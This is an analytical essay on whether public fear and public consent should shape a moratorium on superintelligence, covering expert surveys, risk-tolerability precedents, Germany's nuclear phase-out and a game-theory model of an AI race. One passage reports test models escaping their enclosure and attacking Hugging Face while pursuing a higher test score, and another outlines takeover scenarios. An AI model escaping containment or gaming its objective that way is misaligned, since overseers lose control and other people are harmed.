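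Supporters disagree about how much the prohibition would stop. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as a ban on any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and thought a reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2025, because some company leaders think they are close to superintelligence. The Statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is enough, or who would certify the result.

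### Whether elected governments have already agreed

In a democracy, people elect a government to decide on risks for them instead of consenting to each one in person. HSE's guideline on industrial disasters came about in this way. It is based on the risk from the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames. After Parliament had discussed reports on the danger and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and they did not need every resident's agreement to do so.

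At Canvey, however, somebody estimated the risk and somebody accountable to voters accepted it. Few governments have done either for superintelligence, and those that have never considered the risk can hardly have accepted it for their citizens. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate the danger of extinction from AI, and notes that existing rules deal with separate problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety.

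The objection has become stronger in the United States since that paper appeared, because President Trump considered a slowdown in September 2026 and rejected it. An elected president's decision carries democratic authority even when most voters would have chosen differently. But neither Trump nor Congress has said what chance of extinction Americans should tolerate, or required companies to show that their models stay below it. HSE published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988 because an official inquiry had recommended it and because it thought the public ought to know how large industrial risks were. Elected officials may well have the right to accept the risk from AI on the public's behalf, but they would have a better claim to have done so if they stated how large a risk they were accepting.

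Goodin would also limit the risks a majority may accept. He argues that one reason for having a democracy is to protect people's lives, so a majority may not neglect everyone's life. Permitting a danger might count as neglect if nobody in government had tried to estimate it, but not if it were small and well understood.

### The rest of the world and future generations

Even a large American majority could not consent for people in Brazil or India, who would die in the same catastrophe. Goodin accepts that his principle implies a worldwide electorate, though he grants that this may be politically impossible. A rival principle would give a vote only to people who must obey the law in question, which would leave Brazilians out of American decisions about AI. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that this narrower principle has serious difficulties of its own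 and needs the broader one to supplement it.

The objection applies to both companies and campaigners, since neither can treat American opinion as the world's, even if Americans come to support superintelligence. Chinese respondents have been much more positive than Americans about AI products, and few surveys outside the United States and Britain have asked about extinction. A global vote might go against the prohibition. The nearest practical substitute for such a vote is an agreement among governments, each representing its own people.

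Future people cannot vote, but Goodin thinks their interests limit what today's majorities may decide, and suggests that a public official could defend them. He also argues that one generation must not bind the next, because each should be free to make its own laws. That argument applies to a permanent loss of human control, which would leave later generations living under an AI system they could not remove.

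The requirement for consent applies less clearly to future generations when the risk is extinction. People who never exist cannot object to not being consulted, and philosophers disagree about whether preventing their existence wrongs them. Future generations would also inherit any benefits of superintelligence. An official who represented them might therefore accept a long delay to make superintelligence safe, but would have less reason to accept a permanent ban.

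### People whom AI might save

People with incurable diseases also have a claim. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a prohibition would leave some of them to die, and nobody has asked for their consent to the delay. HSE makes a related point about electricity, which exposes each person to about a one-in-a-million risk of death each year but saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

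HSE puts a person's annual risk of dying from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100. An extra 0.5% a year from AI would raise that by half, so AI would have to halve the death rate from everything else to leave the average person no more likely to die. An old or seriously ill person might gain from that trade, but a healthy twenty-year-old would be worse off for many years, because her ordinary risk of death is already far below 0.5% a year and no cure could reduce it by that much.

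A dying patient may accept a 5% risk for herself, as some do when they try an experimental drug, but that does not entitle her to impose it on healthy strangers. Most people recognise this difference, since no hospital may endanger one patient without his consent in order to save another. People who think only the number of deaths matters will find the difference irrelevant and ask how many people a delay would kill.

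The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's Statement covers only superintelligence, and the introduction to the Statement says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Researchers could still use less capable systems to look for treatments. The claims of the sick count against the prohibition only where a cure needs a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything, and nobody yet knows how many cures do.

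## Whether public fear is a good guide to the danger

Even people who think the public has a right to refuse a risk should want to know whether the public has judged it correctly, because officials must decide how much weight to give the refusal. A patient waiting for a cure, for example, has a stronger complaint against a ban if the danger it is meant to prevent is imaginary.

### The case against trusting public fear

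In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people respond to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Extinction is far more dreadful than an electric shock, so a tiny chance of it might frighten people almost as much as a large one.

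Timur Kuran and Sunstein had already described how such a fear could spread, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People think a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind. News reports supply the examples, people repeat them, and each repetition makes the danger seem more plausible to the next listener. Some people join in because they take others' alarm as evidence, and others because they worry about looking callous if they dissent. One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump. They argued that alarm about it led to costly federal legislation although the evidence of harm to residents' health was thin.

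Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, applied similar reasoning to new technology in 2013. He called an intense public and political reaction to a new medium or device a "technopanic". He explained these panics by arguing that bad news sells, that older people idealise the past, and that people expect a technology to harm others more than themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Taylor Barkley extended the argument to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2025). The paper blames campaigners and credulous journalists for bringing extreme scenarios into the mainstream, and warns that the resulting laws could hold back a useful technology.

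If these writers are right, fear of god-like AI would have spread whether or not the danger was real. Clearer Thinking found that far more people worry about AI's effects on society than on themselves, as Thierer would expect. But warnings about real dangers also spread by repetition, so evidence of a cascade does not show that the fear is unfounded.

Voters also seem to pay some attention to probability. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks, from biased algorithms to extinction. Respondents rated how likely each risk was within a decade or two and, separately, how much damage it would do. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. They could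 therefore tell likelihood from severity, though they might still ignore the difference when deciding what to do. Sunstein mainly had that second problem in mind, and the survey did not test for it.

### What experts expect

The most quoted expert figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median answer to one question put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. Kestin and Soares give the mean as 16.2%. Given that median and mean, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. The 5% is therefore the midpoint of differing estimates, and perhaps few of the researchers hold exactly that view.

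Some researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's methods. A broader question, which every respondent also answered, partly tests Dietterich's objection. It asked them to divide 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The more pointed wording may have raised the highest estimates without changing the typical one.

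A larger survey seems to show the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, collected in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

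The two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. No single worry dominated the answers, and the analysts counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, though most people who fear losing control of AI have that problem in mind. The survey is good evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it did not measure how likely they think extinction is.

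Both surveys predate the events of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, panellists estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than one in ten people worldwide within a five-year span.

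| Survey | Outcome | Median expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

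In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Experts think the catastrophe is five times as likely in the rapid scenario, so two people can disagree about the danger simply because they disagree about the speed of progress. These figures should not reassure anyone much, but they also do not show that extinction is likely, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive.

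Prominent people have given higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It also describes a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. The July 2026 call from frontier employees adds to the wide agreement that the risk deserves attention, but there is no agreement on how large the risk is.

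### Where the public and the experts part

Voters in Gruetzemacher's survey rated the 18 risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap in likelihood was at least twice as wide for existential risks as for risks in general. Voters were also more eager to slow AI down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell which group is mistaken. Voters may be overreacting to vivid dangers such as terrorism, or experts may be playing down risks that their own field creates.

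The samples also limit the comparison, so the direction of the gap between experts and voters is more trustworthy than its size. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and got 120 experts, who were mostly men and had an average age of 32. The voter sample was weighted so heavily that it holds about as much information as a simple random sample of 140 people.

On a more concrete question, the public was less worried than experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

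That figure is hard to reconcile with the polls on extinction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Anything that destroyed humanity would also kill more than 50 people, so if the public believed this, the figure for the smaller disaster should be well above 35%, unless most people expect extinction to come after 2050. Different samples may explain part of the discrepancy. More probably, people answer a question about extinction without connecting it to the ordinary accidents that might come first.

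The public also expects less of AI than specialists do, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because hype has led them to overrate it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a small survey of volunteers, found that 74% of respondents from the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of those who work on AI.

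AI researchers and the public disagree most about AI's benefits. O'Donovan's team compared its survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, so small differences between the groups mean little, but the gap over benefits is too wide to be explained this way. Much of what looks like exaggerated public fear may be low expectations of AI's benefits.

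### Whether knowledge lowers the fear

Americans who say they know a great deal about AI are more worried about it than average. This suggests that the public's fear does not come from ignorance, since such fear should fall as people learn more. However, self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and people may study AI because it worries them.

Experts offer a better test. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always control, and others saw it as an agent that might resist human control. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety research. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well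 or fairly well. Among experts familiar with methods for supervising AI more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. His evidence is consistent with this but does not establish it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views on that claim. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, which they presumably joined because they were already concerned.

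Grace and colleagues found that seniority hardly affected how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. Learning how AI works seems to make people more hopeful about its benefits without settling whether it might end in disaster. Fear of superintelligence is therefore not simply a misunderstanding that education would cure, though 55% of the researchers Grace's team asked attributed concern about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

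### How much expertise settles

Knowing how today's models work may say little about systems that nobody has built. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of advanced AI rest on three questions that technical knowledge cannot answer alone:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology
- what stretch of history makes a sound basis for prediction
- whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall

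On the last question, they suggest that progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that clear them, but that growth accelerates if innovations come faster, because each one makes the next easier. An engineer may know exactly where the present bottlenecks are and still have no special insight into which will happen over fifty years. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

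The wording of a question can mislead AI researchers too. Grace's team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The answers should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Researchers also thought extinction more likely when the question specified loss of control as the cause, although that is only one way it could happen.

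More evidence on the speed of AI progress has appeared since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Later that year, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these famous mathematical problems. One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but it fits a pattern of progress arriving sooner than the panel expected. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, a level the panel had expected around the end of the year.

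Experts respond to such news more than the public does. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The public's forecast rose by 0.07. So although expertise settles less than it seems to, public opinion is not a better guide to AI's effect on society. Fisher and Severini want more historians, philosophers and political theorists involved, which is different from deferring to polls. They also ask only whether AI will transform society, not whether the change would be dangerous.

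### Whether people fear the wrong thing

Some critics accept that AI does harm but think superintelligence is the wrong thing to fear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the most developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. In their view, people would keep control of AI by familiar means, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and would rather make society resilient to accidents than restrict who may build AI.

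Expert opinion in 2026 is split on how large AI's impact will be. Panellists gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as normal. They gave a combined 35% chance to the two higher levels on the scale, where AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against the accident that frightened the industry. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing a test, and they did damage without any customer adopting them. The enclosure meant to hold them was the sort of familiar control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it failed. They could fairly answer that the damage was limited and that better security might prevent a repeat. The incident weakens their confidence in control more than their case for resilience, because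 a company that prepares for rogue software is safer no matter who built the software.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further and calls AGI a myth. He argues that no machine has a general intelligence that could grow without limit, that people wrongly credit software with desires of its own, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine power over the physical world. Mueller may be right that AI has no desire for power, but a system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In the Hugging Face attack, the models were only pursuing a higher test score.

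His claim about physical power has held up better so far. The models got into computers, but nothing in the incident suggests that they could have kept power stations running or defended themselves against people determined to unplug them. Anyone who fears extinction has to explain how an AI would get from breaking into computers to having that kind of physical power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual answer, in which a superintelligent system plans ahead, manipulates people and anticipates attempts to stop it. That answer assumes an intelligence far beyond the models of July 2026, so the incident can neither confirm nor refute it.

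AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, objects instead that talk of AGI and the distant future distracts from people whom AI already harms, for example through discrimination or surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues break this kind of argument into steps and find gaps. Critics say that fear of extinction feeds investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Critics also say that this fear lets technology executives dominate the debate, yet academics and civil society groups signed the 2023 extinction statement too. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the debate.

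The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction among readers, and the British public's top three concerns are all present-day harms. AlgorithmWatch's complaint may still hold for legislators, but it gives no reason to think the danger from superintelligence is small, since people can face both that danger and present-day harms.

### How often technology scares prove false

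Another reason to discount public fear is that people have been wrong before. Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of what they say were false alarms, and if most alarms about technology are false, this one probably is too.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They concluded that in only four had a government regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. These were the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and cases involving the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists had not yet settled whether it was real, or nobody had regulated it.

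Hansen and Tickner's figure of 4 false alarms in 88 measures how reliable critics' lists are, not how often alarms are false, because they began with cases that critics had already picked out. To learn how often alarms are false, a researcher would need a list of all alarms, drawn up before anyone knew how they ended. Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes groundless panics that led to no regulation, though these would still show that the public had misjudged a danger. Both men favour precaution, so a sceptic might have sorted some disputed cases differently.

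The other side's evidence is just as selective. A historian of technopanics will include the fuss about comic books and leave out asbestos. The case studies in the *Late Lessons* reports are mostly of warnings that officials should have heeded. Successful prevention confuses the record further, because a warning can look foolish once engineers have repaired the fault before it causes an accident.

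Every past prediction that humanity was about to go extinct has failed, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one. No researcher could correct this bias in the record. The failures are a good reason to distrust prophets who claim certainty, but they are little help in estimating the risk from a technology that does not yet exist. The history of false alarms therefore gives officials little reason to lower their estimate of the danger from AI and no reason to raise it.

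### What the public can judge

Whether a given chance of disaster is worth taking is a question about values, on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority. Specialists may even judge it worse than other people do when they stand to gain. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of people who work on AI thought companies should be free to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Knowing how training works does not entitle those who benefit from it to decide who bears the losses, and Loakman and Lin raise the possibility of a conflict of interest. The same concern applies to the risk of extinction, and the public's claim to be asked for consent does not depend on how well it can forecast that risk.

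People can also judge sensibly whom to trust, because they can see who profits, who has broken promises and who reports accidents promptly. Experts largely agree with them. In Gruetzemacher's survey, only about 15% of experts thought AI companies should manage the risks of advanced AI, compared with 26% of voters. More than half of each group preferred international bodies. People can still misjudge whom to trust, particularly when they follow their party's view. Since late 2024, confidence in AI has risen among Republicans and fallen among Democrats.

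The public is a poor source of probabilities. Its answers depend on the wording of the question, conflict with one another and change little when the technology does. Experts have some of the same faults and disagree widely, so an official who needs a number should take a range from several groups of forecasters and ask what would have to be true for the high end to be right. A poll showing that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk is no substitute for that, and a fall to 40% would not be evidence that AI had become safer. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that AI researchers tend to assume the public lacks knowledge. They have a point on this question, though researchers lack knowledge about it too.

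Technical remedies are even harder for outsiders to assess. Few voters could say whether perplexity is a good measure of a model's power, and specialists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about it. Wide support for "guardrails" in a poll doesn't establish that they would keep an advanced system under control. Voters can reasonably insist that a company show its containment works before it trains a stronger model, but someone with the right skills and no share in the profits has to check.

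## What slowing down would cost, and whether rivals would pull ahead

Independent checks take time. Opponents of a slowdown say the delay would postpone whatever advanced AI can do for people and might let countries that kept going build it first.

### What a year of delay costs

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He also expects AI to bring large gains in science, poverty reduction and quality of life. A delay postpones these gains for most people, but anyone who dies the year before a cure arrives will never benefit from it.

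A rough calculation can compare those deaths with the risk of extinction. Suppose the choice is between building superintelligence now and building it a year later, and assume that:

- about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year
- superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone
- every death counts equally, and people not yet born do not count
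- developers spend the extra year on safety, which lowers the chance of extinction by *d* percentage points
- nobody else builds superintelligence in the meantime

The delay then causes at most 30 million deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so the delay prevents as many deaths as it causes when *d* is 0.375.

| Fall in the chance of extinction (*d*) | Expected lives saved | Net effect of the delay |
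|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.8 million | 29.2 million lives lost |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 22 million lives lost |
| 0.375 points | 30 million | None |
| 1 point | 80 million | 50 million lives saved |

The result depends mostly on *d*, the chance of extinction. For the delay to be worthwhile, a year of safety work would have to remove about a thirteenth of the danger if the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is right, and nearly all of it if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. The other assumptions matter less, except for whether future generations count. If they do, extinction becomes so much worse that almost any reduction in risk justifies the delay.

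Nobody has measured *d*, and it depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies that had recently slowed down needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. If companies spent a year only waiting, just as many lives would be lost to the delay, and nobody would be safer.

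The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asking how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the rapid growth that AI might bring by fully automating labour. They found that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if some risk remained.

How much extinction risk people would accept in return for growth depends on how much they value extra wealth once they are already rich. If the benefit of more wealth levels off, no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything, but a large enough fortune can if the benefit keeps rising without limit. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones assumed that it keeps rising and found that people would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for decades of very fast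 growth. With a more cautious assumption, the acceptable risk fell to a few per cent. He also found that people would accept more risk for longer lives than for higher incomes, which makes the medical argument against delay stronger than the economic one.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany gave up nuclear power, a technology its public feared, and researchers have tried to estimate the cost. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest ones to shut down, although nothing had changed in Germany's own reactors. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, and the anti-nuclear Greens took over. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three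 stopped in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity made up most of the shortfall. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from air pollution, which they estimated killed about 1,100 additional people a year. The 2022 published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, gave a lower range of €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the avoided risk of an accident was worth much less than this cost.

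Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato reached a similar figure in 2019. They estimated that Germany could still prevent 16,000 deaths by 2035, or just under 1,000 a year, by closing coal plants instead of its remaining reactors.

Both estimates depend on what Germany would have done otherwise. Defenders of the phase-out say it encouraged the country to build wind and solar power, and coal generation did fall sharply in later years. If Germany would have built less renewable power with its reactors running, the estimates are too high. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002 with a similar end date, so fear after Fukushima mainly reversed Merkel's extension. Researchers calculated the 1,100 deaths from the amount of pollution and the known link between pollution and mortality, not from records of individual deaths.

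The value of avoiding an accident is even harder to settle. An ethics commission that advised Merkel in 2011 included Ortwin Renn, one of the researchers behind the theory of how society amplifies risks. Some of its members thought no one could weigh a nuclear catastrophe against ordinary harms, because its damage had no clear limit. Others were willing to weigh them but thought Germany had safer sources of energy. Both groups recommended closing the reactors. The second group's reasoning was sound only if safer sources replaced the reactors, and for years coal supplied much of the replacement power.

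Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a government can respond to a dreaded danger and neglect a less frightening one that kills more people. A slowdown in AI could repeat that mistake if officials counted only the catastrophe they might prevent and ignored the patients who would wait longer for treatment. The public may not support the decision later. When Germany's last reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the decision was wrong.

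The comparison with Germany's nuclear phase-out is weaker on the size of the danger, because superintelligence might kill everyone and even the worst reactor accident would have left most Germans alive. Germany also gave up electricity that its reactors were already producing, whereas a moratorium would forgo benefits that are still forecasts. The moratorium could end when its conditions were met, but a dismantled reactor cannot be restarted.

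Coal also has no obvious counterpart in AI. If companies stopped training stronger models, people would still have today's medicine and AI, and neither would become more dangerous. The exception would be a slowdown that let a less careful developer build superintelligence first, because that developer's system would be the counterpart of coal.

### The race argument

The calculation above assumed that nobody else would build superintelligence during the year of delay. If a more reckless country did, *d* could be negative, and the delay would both lead to more deaths and increase the danger. People who make the race argument believe this would happen if public fear held back developers in only one country.

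*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. He accepted that some guardrails might be needed but said "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted safety measures, provided the country did not lose its edge. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), neither major legislation nor global cooperation looked likely before a serious incident.

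Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian government could use to make its rule permanent. He also argued that a lead makes safety possible, because a country can stop for six months to solve a problem if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. On this view, someone who fears losing control of AI should want the more careful side to be as far ahead as possible.

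Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down. Trump's version includes no such plan, and a country that always uses its lead to go faster gets no safety from it. The argument also assumes that winning is very valuable, which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told interviewers that Chinese developers face the same problem and might agree to slow down together.

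### A moratorium as a game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used game theory to test whether a country would always do better by racing. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

In the game, two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. One of them eventually builds it. The system is safe if that state paused, but if it raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both states.

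A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1 and as much as the winner when *W* is 0. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, measured on the same scale, so *C* = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning. If its rival pauses, a state that races multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, compared with its odds when both states make the same choice. Here *B* = *r* ÷ *σ*, where *r* is the risk from racing (0.15) and *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

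Setting the expected payoffs from pausing and racing equal gives two thresholds. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ *r*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*) × *W* ÷ *r*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If two equally capable states (*P* = 0.5) compete in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), *B* is 1.5 and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The table gives one state's expected payoff at three costs of losing control.

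| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described among the labs. When *C* is 5, each state wants to do what the other does, so they will pause if they trust each other and race if they do not. When *C* is 10, each state should pause even if its rival races, because adding its own reckless effort would only make things worse.

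The thresholds change when one state has a lead. If that state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes 4.3. The trailing state will then pause too, as long as *C* is at least 2.8. When *C* is 5, a mutual pause is therefore the only stable outcome, whereas equally matched states might still race. In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead can make restraint easier. But if *C* is lower and the lead is larger, the leader may pause while the trailing state races to overtake it.

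Greater uncertainty also favours a pause, since a state gains less from racing when it is unsure that moving faster will let it win. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### How fear could change the outcome

Governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, rather than its actual severity. In a democracy, public fear can raise that estimate, either because leaders come to share the fear or because they expect voters to punish them for ignoring it. A large enough rise would move the states from a race to a situation where each would pause if it trusted the others to do the same, and from there to a mutual pause.

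Public fear has to reach both governments to lower the risk much. Suppose the American government rates the harm of a catastrophe at 10 and the Chinese government rates it at 1. The United States pauses, China races, and China wins 82% of the time. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because China's system is as dangerous as before. Trump says he wants to avoid this outcome. Chinese people tend to like AI products and cannot vote their leaders out, so fear would probably have to reach Beijing by some means other than public pressure.

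Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Americans were about as worried about extinction in April 2026 as in April 2023, and Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office in 2025. Events since their paper was published in May 2026, including the companies' own calls for a slowdown, support their view better.

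A government must also believe the danger is likely. If it put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 1% but still expected the same gain in speed, the threshold for joining a rival's pause would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Many leaders would agree that extinction is terrible but doubt that it will happen. Two governments can therefore keep racing because they disagree about the probability, even if they agree about the stakes.

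In the model, a pause costs nothing in lost cures and removes all danger, which makes it look too attractive. The game also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments answer to parties, companies and elections, and that more players would probably make a moratorium harder. Their thresholds show that racing is not always in a state's interest, but they don't show how high the real cost must be.

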